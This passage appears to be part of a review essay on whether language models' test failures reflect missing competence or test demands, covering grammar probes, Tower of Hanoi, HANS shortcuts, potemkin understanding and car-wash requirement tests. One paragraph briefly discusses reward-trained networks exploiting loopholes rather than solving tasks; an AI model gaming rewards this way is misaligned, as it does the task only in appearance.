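If a model's answers were based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random seed. Song and colleagues found that they do not. The answers seem to come from real knowledge of grammar, but not from the knowledge that sets the probabilities, so describing the wrong answers as a failure to express what the model knows may be misleading.

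Here too, models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. Song and colleagues' scoring may have contributed, because it averaged the strength of a model's preference over both orders of the sentences, which cancels any constant lean towards "1" or "2". Hu and Frank scored each order separately, so a strong enough lean could pull a model's score down to 50% even if it preferred the grammatical sentence.

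In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages and newer models. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. The table shows percentage accuracy. The averages cover the largest model tested in each of six families.

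| Models | Probability | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average, before post-training | 81.9 | 70.1 |
| Average, after post-training | 78.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, before | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, after | 76.1 | 82.3 |

On average, these models still scored higher when tested by their sentence probabilities than when asked, and Chen and Jumelet say that post-trained models keep grammatical knowledge they can't articulate. But Gemma 4, a recent Google model, scored higher when asked after post-training. Post-training lowered its score by nearly 10 points on sentence probabilities but by only 2 points on its answers, so it probably changed the probabilities for reasons that have little to do with grammatical competence. The chat format may also matter, because the researchers scored post-trained models on sentences placed inside a chat, where an isolated sentence is unusual.

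*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) added a third measure, a simple probe trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones by the model's vector for the last token of each sentence. The tests covered three models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights, each in a basic and a chat version. On syntax, the models averaged 56% when asked, while the probe reached 97%. Sentence probabilities gave results in between. Chat training improved the models' answers about grammar but hardly changed the probe's results.

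He and colleagues therefore treat the probe as the best guide to competence and doubt that sentence probability measures it accurately. The probe also classifies sentences one at a time, which is what the critics wanted. But like other probes, it may have learned some grammar from its own training examples. He and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on random vectors, but those vectors contain no information about the words, so the comparison can't rule this out.

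The probe might also be detecting improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) controls for this well by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then do no better than chance at judging the grammar of new sentences.

### Counting in letter puzzles

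The argument over task demands has spread from grammar to reasoning. In one letter-string analogy, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins M, X, A, Q, T, for example, then the letter two places after A is T. Performance fell, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program that runs code.

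People also have to keep track of steps, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that this may not hold them back, especially when they can look at the shuffled alphabet as they work. The same demand could therefore lower a model's score far more than a person's. This is a plausible explanation of the drop, but a model might instead have relied on familiar runs of letters in the ordinary alphabet without grasping the general idea of moving two places on.

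To separate the explanations, researchers could test counting on its own, or print each letter's position beside it and leave the model to find the analogy. If the model still failed with the positions printed, the failure would be harder to attribute to counting. Letting the model write and run code is also a reasonable way to remove the need to count, as long as it still has to work out the rule itself.

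### Computing time before the answer

A test can also stop a model before it has done enough computation. The experimental model that repeats its internal computation shows this unusually clearly, because the repetitions add no text. In the case Millière and Rathkopf describe, the test sentence is about someone who wanted to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The choices are "glow sticks" and "jars".

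After a few repetitions, the model gives "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". With more repetitions, "glow sticks" eventually becomes much more probable. The change on this one sentence could be luck, but the model's scores on sets of reasoning problems also improved with more repetitions.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. If a test limits the length of that chain, they can likewise fail problems they would otherwise solve.

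In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether such a limit explained a failure reported in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In that paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly long puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. They could handle small stacks, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

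Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had reached a limit on output length. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well on the fifteen-disk puzzle. He also noticed that some longer versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so the models could only fail them.

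The objection is decisive for those versions of the river puzzle, but the output limit explains only part of the Hanoi result. If each move takes about ten tokens (pieces of text), a fifteen-disk solution takes over 300,000, far more than the limit of 64,000. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000, yet the models were already failing at around that size, and one of them often made its first mistake about 100 moves in. Near the size at which they collapsed, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

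Even so, a score of zero on a long puzzle can exaggerate a model's weakness. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only about a 36% chance of listing 1,023 moves without a mistake, and at 99% it has almost no chance. Lawsen's program avoids this problem, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could remember the program without being able to carry out its steps. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the procedure, which hardly helped. The models probably knew how to solve the puzzle but could not follow the method reliably for hundreds of steps. This is a lack of competence only if the test is meant to measure carrying out a procedure rather than knowing one.

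## Comparing people and models under the same conditions

Few people could list the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, but hardly anyone would conclude that they don't understand the puzzle. We are less likely to excuse a model's mistakes. That may be reasonable, since we have plenty of other evidence that people can reason. But the evidence that a model lacks some human ability is often a gap between human and model scores, which means little if the people and the model took different tests.

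### Three ways to make a comparison fairer

Firestone borrows the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from research on animals. People and machines take in information and respond in different ways, so their scores can differ even if their underlying abilities are similar. His examples from image recognition illustrate three remedies.

- **Give the machine human limits.** A change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make an image classifier call an orange a power drill. But the human eye blurs fine detail, and some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. To turn a cat into a dog for these classifiers, the change had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
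- **Give people the machine's limits.** Classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would just describe the pattern, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each side.** Ullman and colleagues showed people and classifiers small patches of photographs. People's accuracy collapsed once the patches shrank below a critical size, while the classifiers' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches using human viewers. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using a classifier's responses, its accuracy collapsed abruptly too.

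The third remedy is the easiest to abuse, because a researcher who can choose a different task for each side could keep changing the machine's task until the machine passes. Firestone compares it to research on rewards, where experimenters give rats water and adults money. Money would clearly be a poor way to test how rats learn from rewards. A change to a machine's task needs a similar reason that doesn't depend on the machine doing better afterwards.

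Fair testing can also confirm a difference between people and models. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The remedies for unfair comparisons don't help here, because both sides had the same two labels to choose from, the images were simple, and giving the networks human limits could hardly help them on a task that people do better. Firestone concludes that these networks really do differ from people, though he allows that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability.

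### Inflated standards for people

A comparison can also go wrong by overestimating people. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability. Comparative psychologists have made this mistake with chimpanzees. In some studies, the human participants sat in a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on such comforts.

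Buckner thinks that critics of neural networks make similar mistakes. For example, they complain that a network needs millions of labelled photographs, while a child can learn from a single encounter with an object. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner estimates that those ten minutes could count as tens of thousands of training examples. His estimate seems generous, because successive views of a toy are nearly alike and presumably teach less than the same number of different photographs, but counting the encounter as one example is clearly too low.

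Another complaint is that networks trained by reward find loopholes instead of learning to solve the problem. Buckner replies that people do this too, for instance when an online game gives too much reward for some tedious action. That is a fair point about people, but it is little evidence that the networks can solve the problem. A network that has only ever exploited a loophole may have no other way to play, whereas a person who exploits one may also be able to play properly, and we can check this by watching them play other games.

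Buckner aims to rebut bad arguments against networks, not to prove that they think as people do. He leaves language aside as needing separate treatment, but one dispute about grammar closely resembles his chimpanzee example.

### Agreement in nested sentences

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared Italian speakers with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers disabled each of the network's 1,300 units in turn and found that only a few carried the number of a subject (singular or plural) across a long gap to its verb. They predicted that the network would have trouble with nested sentences, keeping track of one distant subject but not two.

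They tested this with four types of sentence, shown here in translation.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Short, successive | The son says that the boy loves |
| Long, successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Short, nested | The son that the boy observes avoids |
| Long, nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the last sentence, "loves" goes with "girl" and "avoids" goes with "son", so a reader has to remember the number of both subjects at once. In the long successive sentence, the reader has already matched "son" with its verb before "friend" appears. Each noun could be singular or plural, so each sentence type with three nouns has eight versions.

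The network passed if it gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. The Italian speakers had to detect verbs with the wrong number. Both did worse on the inner verb ("loves") than on the outer one ("avoids"), even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, people stayed above chance while the network fell below it, which means it systematically gave the wrong form the higher probability.

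Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network had not achieved genuine recursive processing, the ability to apply a rule again inside its own result. But they attributed the failure to a shortage of memory, which is also how linguists explain people's trouble with centre-embedded sentences. Unlike a reader with a pencil, the LSTM has no way to make up for the shortage, so its grammar is harder to separate from its memory.

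In a second study, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) examined whether newer networks did better. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa on English sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". The table gives the error rates for the GPT-2 models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

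| Verb | Without "near the cabinet" | With "near the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ("holds") | Close to 0% | Over 50% in the worst condition |
| Outer ("are") | Up to about 20% | Under 50% in every condition |

The models did worst when a singular noun came between two plural ones. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they preferred "hold" to "holds". The RoBERTa models failed there too, and also when a plural noun came between two singular ones. Adding three words lowered all six models' performance on the inner verb from near-perfect to below chance. The study describes this performance as brittle compared with human processing.

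That comparison has several weaknesses. The models scored below chance in only one or two of the eight conditions. The study tested no people itself, so it compared Italian speakers from the first experiment with models of English. The two Italian transformers it tested did badly even on the short nested sentences, probably because they had too little training.

The choice of language may matter because the English plural "hold" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", so it is far more common than "holds". The 2020 study gave this imbalance as one reason for using Italian. An English model that fails to identify the subject might produce the more common form, and the GPT-2 models made more errors when the correct verb was singular.

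### Examples for the models

Lampinen also noticed, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, that the people in the experiment had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models got each sentence with no introduction. Lampinen retested the task with two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The prompt contained two or eight example sentences, followed by the test sentence.

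Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with only two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than the people were given.

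The retest used a different prompt and much larger models, Chinchilla rather than GPT-2, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 would have done well with the same help. But the same models did better with eight examples than with two, so the prompt must have made some of the difference.

The two example sentences can't contain the rules of English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed beforehand. But in sentences like the one about the keys, the next verb always agrees with the second noun, and a model could copy that pattern from the examples without keeping track of clauses. The pattern fails with deeper nesting, where the relevant noun may be the third or fourth. Chinchilla's success at several depths makes it less likely that the model relied on this pattern, though it could have used a more complicated one.

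The same objection applies to people, who learn from feedback which of their answers were wrong and could use that to discover a trick of their own. If examples in a prompt disqualify Chinchilla's score, training and feedback should disqualify the human scores too. Lampinen also points out that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people received. A researcher could reasonably prepare both people and models or neither, but the original comparison prepared only the people.

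The two kinds of preparation are not quite equivalent, though. Most people are unfamiliar with detecting agreement errors in an experiment and need the task explained. A language model already predicts the next word, and reading off its probabilities is usually the less demanding method in other grammar tests, so it isn't clear what GPT-2 needed explained.

One possible answer is that a model predicts what people write, including their errors. People make more agreement errors when a noun of a different number comes between the subject and its verb. After "the man near the cabinets", a plural verb might be a reasonable prediction if the text is careless. Two correct examples could lead the model to predict careful text without teaching it any grammar. This would explain why so little help was enough, but the scores alone don't establish it.

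Lampinen's result is good evidence that Chinchilla could handle these sentences and that a test without examples can underestimate a model. It doesn't show that Chinchilla's grammar is better than a person's. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a large amount of earlier text, while human memory fades. People's performance on long nested sentences may therefore fall short of their competence.

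### How people do on HANS

The human scores on HANS also depend on who took the test and how carefully. McCoy and colleagues paid crowdworkers $2 each to judge 57 HANS pairs and ten control pairs. In half of the controls the hypothesis repeated the premise, and in the other half it negated the premise ("The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer"). The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got any control wrong. This removed 105 of the 200 participants, who had averaged 4.2 seconds per pair, compared with 8.9 seconds for the 95 who remained.

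The 95 crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, while the three linguists averaged 97%. Crowdworkers in other research scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. BERT averages about 55% over both halves of HANS, about 21 percentage points below the crowdworkers, who were 21 points below the linguists.

The linguists probably took greater care than the crowdworkers and had a stricter idea of what it means for one sentence to imply another. The two groups probably don't differ much in their ability to tell who paid whom. Comparing BERT only with the linguists would mean comparing it with people at their best. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that such comparisons should measure human performance as rigorously as machine performance.

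The pattern of errors is more informative than average accuracy. Crowdworkers correctly classified 75% of the pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% of those in which it didn't. BERT correctly classified about 98% and 12%, respectively.

To see why the balance matters, suppose that someone uses the overlap rule on a share $s$ of the pairs and judges the rest properly, with accuracy $a$. The rule is always right on the valid pairs in HANS and always wrong on the invalid ones, so the expected accuracies are

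$$\text{valid} = s + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{invalid} = (1-s)\,a$$

The difference between the two, $s$, is 86 points for BERT, which suggests that something like the overlap rule determines most of its answers. For the crowdworkers it is −2 points, so the rule can't explain many of their errors unless an opposite tendency cancels out its effect. McCoy and colleagues likewise conclude that the shortcuts are unlikely to be causing the human errors.

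The controls would have removed anyone who answered "entailment" every time, but a worker could have relied on word overlap throughout and still passed all ten. The overlap rule gives the right answer when the premise is repeated, and it doesn't apply when the premise is negated, because the negation adds new words.

This comparison is fairer to BERT than the nested-sentence experiment was to GPT-2, because BERT had already trained on labelled examples of the task. But McCoy and colleagues' participants could read instructions, while BERT had to learn what the labels meant from the examples. To put people under the same limits, researchers could show them MNLI pairs labelled with meaningless symbols, then test them on HANS. Most would probably guess that the symbols had something to do with implication, because they already know that concept. If some relied on word overlap instead, BERT's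 reliance on it would look less strange.

### Shortcuts in human comprehension

People can have balanced scores and still use shortcuts. Bever argued in *The Cognitive Basis for Linguistic Structures* (1970) that listeners rely on rules of thumb, such as taking a noun, a verb and another noun in sequence to be an actor, an action and its object. This works for most English sentences. Bever's best-known example of a misleading sentence is "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced past the barn" describes the horse (someone raced it past the barn, and it fell). Most readers first take "raced" to be the main verb and are then baffled by "fell".

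McCoy and colleagues drew on this tradition for several of their constructions. HANS includes "The senators paid in the office danced", which has the same structure as the sentence about the horse and does not imply "The senators paid in the office". BERT scored 0% on pairs of this type.

They also cite an experiment by Christianson and colleagues (2001), in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". The sentence means that the violin gathered dust while Jerry played, yet some participants answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. They had first read "the violin" as the object of "played", and that mistaken reading still affected their answers after they finished the sentence. HANS also includes sentences like this, and BERT scored 10% on them.

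Psychologists don't usually infer from such errors that people lack the relevant syntax, because a good deal of other evidence suggests that they have it. A comma after "played" prevents the misreading, and most people can see their mistake when someone points it out. They also understand many other sentences that begin with such a clause. Some of the wrong answers may not come from syntax, since a reader who knows that Jerry was playing something might guess that it was the only instrument mentioned.

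A critic who excuses people in this way should accept similar evidence for a model. There is some for BERT, which can usually find a verb's subject when it has to predict the verb's form. But the parallel holds for only part of HANS. Three of the fifteen types of misleading pair can cause readers to misread a sentence at first, and people could be using a shortcut on only those three without it showing in their overall scores. "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't cause this kind of misreading, yet BERT often concludes from it that the lawyer called the judge.

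People and BERT also need different kinds of help to correct their errors. A reader who misreads a sentence can recover with a comma or a second look, without learning any more English. BERT needed hundreds of extra training pairs, which changed its weights, before it reliably rejected swaps. This doesn't prove that BERT lacked the syntax, but it makes its errors less like a person's momentary misreading.

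### The same items on both sides

Some recent experiments give people and models the same material. Lappin describes one by Jang and colleagues (2026), who asked both groups to rate sentences for how natural they sounded. Some sentences were well formed, and others had oddities introduced by machine translation. Each sentence appeared with a relevant picture, an irrelevant picture or no picture.

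Without a picture, several models' ratings closely matched people's. The best model, a version of GPT-4o, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pictures hardly affected people's ratings but moved the models' towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings shift in the same way when they read a passage of text before the sentence, possibly because the passage takes up some of their attention.

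Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a picture while judging a sentence, whereas a model processes the picture as part of the sentence's context. If so, the same materials placed different demands on people and models. A model that gave a strange rating when shown an irrelevant picture might still have judged the sentence well without it. Using the same items makes such differences visible, but researchers still have to find out what each item requires of people and of models.

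Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't necessarily close the gap between them, either. In another study that Lappin reports, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) compared stories that people and five models wrote about the same sequences of film images, first with short instructions and later with longer ones. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45 with the short instructions, compared with 0.48 and 0.46 with the longer ones. One model, Llama 4 Scout, rose from 0.32 to 0.38, so a study using only the short instructions would have underestimated its ability.

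Lappin also argues that language models rely on pattern recognition in natural language inference, because they do well on test pairs like their training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. But crowdworkers' scores also fall, from 92% on MNLI to 76% on HANS. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is much stronger when all the errors are ones a shortcut would produce, as is true of BERT but not of the crowdworkers.

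Models' errors sometimes resemble people's. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, asked people and models questions about everyday situations. The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. They also made apparently disastrous mistakes by applying the wrong picture of the situation, often in ways that resembled human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan think these results cast doubt on some established tests of human understanding. If a model can pass a test through surface associations, a person may be able to as well, so a high human score is weaker evidence of understanding than psychologists had assumed.

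## The case that a failure shows a missing concept

Fairer tests sometimes reveal an ability that an earlier test missed, but only if the model has the ability. A simple argument suggests that in many shortcut failures it does not:

1. To have a concept is to apply it reliably across the cases it covers, including unfamiliar ones.
2. The model does not apply the concept reliably across those cases.
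3. So the model lacks the concept.

Suppose a child thinks that mammals are furry animals that live on land. The child is right about dogs, cows and mice, but says that whales aren't mammals. This child has a cruder concept of a mammal, which agrees with ours on familiar animals. It would be odd to say that the child has our concept and merely fails to apply it to whales. Likewise, a model that relies on word overlap may have only a cruder concept of implication, which agrees with ours on most MNLI examples.

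### How reliable a concept's use has to be

The first premise is too strong if it allows no exceptions. People who lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses still have the concept of a subject. The premise therefore has to mean "reliably under reasonable conditions", which brings back the distinction between competence and performance. It still has some force, because if a model never applies a concept under ordinary conditions, it isn't clear what we would add by saying that the model has it.

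Reliability also comes in degrees. The hundred copies of BERT scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps, and no score in that range is an obvious threshold for having a concept. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, argue that understanding is better seen as a matter of degree. On this view, a failure shows that a model has less of a concept. How much less depends on how many kinds of case the model gets wrong and how much help it needs to get them right. An average score is a poor measure of this, since a model that uses only the overlap rule gets 50% on HANS without any grasp of implication.

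The second premise depends on which concept we mean. BERT's errors on swaps count against its having a concept of implication, but not against its having concepts of subject and object, which it uses quite reliably to predict verb forms. To show that a model lacks a concept altogether, a critic would need to find failures across its different uses.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

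In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing how well models define a concept with how well they use it. They start from the premise that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can expose the mistake.

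They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible use of the concept as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

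A person who answers every question in the keystone set $S$ correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. This inference works for language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. A model that answers them all correctly but still misapplies the concept has "potemkin" understanding, named after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

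In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a line to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". Asked separately, it seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce new ones that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the percentage of errors on concepts that the model had defined correctly. (The published classification rates are doubled, so that guessing scores 1. These are the plain error rates, for which guessing would give 50%.)

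| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |

These results are good evidence that we can infer less from a model's correct definition than from a person's. A defender of the competence reading can accept that, since a model can learn to repeat a definition from the many texts that contain it. The harder question is whether the errors show the concepts are missing.

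Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so the claim that people would not make these errors rests on examples. It is convincing for "out" and "soft" but less so for the psychology items, in which models judged whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of those posts.

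A follow-up analysis made the keystone harder by adding up to four classification questions to the definition. It counted a model as understanding a concept if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four extra questions. Ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a model that gets each question right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would meet it only about 39% of the time ($0.91^{10} \approx 0.39$). Someone who accepts degrees of understanding might well say that such a model mostly has the concept.

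Mancoridis and colleagues also argue that models have conflicting versions of the same concept. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. In a second test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer as wrong.

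Disagreement between a model's answers is a real fault, but these two tests gave very different results for the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers disagreed 31% of the time on the first test and 18% on the second, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's disagreed 5% of the time on the first and 43% on the second. If both tests measured how firmly a model grasps its concepts, their results should be more similar. The second test used different subject matter, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but some of the errors probably come from writing or grading questions rather than from the concepts.

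The rhyme example fits the competence reading fairly well. GPT-4o knew the scheme and could judge the rhyme, so it had the abilities it needed but failed to combine them while writing. A critic could reply that having the concept of an ABAB poem means being able to combine them. Both descriptions seem reasonable. They match on what GPT-4o can and can't do, but differ on how much a concept has to include.

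### Explaining a rule without following it

Zhang (2025) makes a similar argument about procedures in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Its justification was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite answer. GPT-4o made the same mistake and brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could explain how to compare decimals. Claude used this same pair as its example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger.

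Zhang calls the ability to explain a rule "comprehension" and the ability to carry it out reliably "competence", so the second word has a narrower meaning here than it does for Millière and Rathkopf. He traces the gap between the two to three features of language models:

- A model's initial vector for a symbol averages over all the contexts in which the symbol appears, so the vectors for "9.11" mix decimals with dates and version numbers.
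- The parts of the network that produce new values can only approximate exact operations by matching patterns.
- Training a model to predict the next word gives it no mechanism by which a rule it can state would control what it does.

The worked example is hard for this account to explain. Claude got the same comparison right, with the same weights, when it set it out digit by digit, which suggests that the form of the question caused the error. Zhang could answer that Claude was only imitating textbook explanations it had read, without comparing the numbers. Asking Claude to compare many unfamiliar pairs of decimals in the same way would help settle this, because imitation should lead to errors on some pairs that a working procedure should get right.

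Zhang also expects the problem to persist in larger models, because he attributes it to how they are built and trained. Newer results make that hard to believe, at least for models that can write out their reasoning. On the proof problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.23 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.51 when the task required only a yes or no, but guessing could account for much of that.

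Zhang restricts his analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, which he regards as ways around the limitation. This protects his claim about a single pass through the network but makes it much less interesting, because people who need a pencil for long division still understand it.

### Small edits and large swings

If a model has a concept, changes that don't affect the concept shouldn't affect its answers much. Zhang cites *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers made the models' accuracy vary noticeably, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65%.

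If a model can solve a problem only with particular numbers, there is little reason to think it understands the problem. Failures caused by irrelevant clauses may not show a missing concept. School problems rarely include facts that the solution doesn't need, so a model, like a pupil, might reasonably try to use every number it sees. That habit doesn't explain why a model fails when only the numbers change, though harder arithmetic might.

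A more informative test changes the one fact that determines the right answer. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a model that answers "drive" might do so just because driving seems the safer recommendation, and not because the car has to be there. They therefore also asked about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

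Li and colleagues tested how models weigh distance against the need for the car. They asked seven openly available models about trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that treats the car as a requirement should answer "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

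At 100 metres, six of the seven models still preferred walking. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer largely because it already had little preference for walking. Its score for walking 10 metres to the coffee shop was only 0.9 on a logarithmic scale. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, enough to make it choose driving at every distance.

These results look like masked information, since the need for the car moves every model toward the right answer and the short distance usually outweighs it. But the critic has a strong argument against this reading, because a requirement can't be outweighed by other considerations. Anyone who understands why the car must be at the car wash would drive it there, however short the walk. A model that weighs the requirement against the distance may represent the relevant fact without understanding that it decides the answer.

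Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a tiny edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about how to move it. They measured selectivity,

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model takes the precaution when the requirement applies and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the edit has removed the requirement. A model that always takes the precaution has perfect accuracy on the first kind of question but a selectivity of zero. The scores come from July 2026 versions of the models.

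| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, the best model did about as well as the raters, so it is hard to argue that language models in general can't grasp unstated requirements. The case that GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout lack the concept is stronger, especially for questions like the one about the car wash. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models tested chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

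If a model has the concept but overlooks the requirement, a reminder should help. Adding the missing fact (for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry) did help the models that had overlooked it most often. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause did. General advice to think step by step or list the necessary conditions hardly helped. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. This is some evidence that the failures weren't just due to inattention.

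### How newer models do on shortcut tests

The original failure on HANS is now much smaller. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNLI and on all of HANS, where guessing gets 50%.

| Model | Source | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | *UNMASK* (2026) | 85 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | *C2PO* (2025) | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) | 91 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-based model, trained against shortcuts | *C2PO* (2025) | 66 | 99.6 |

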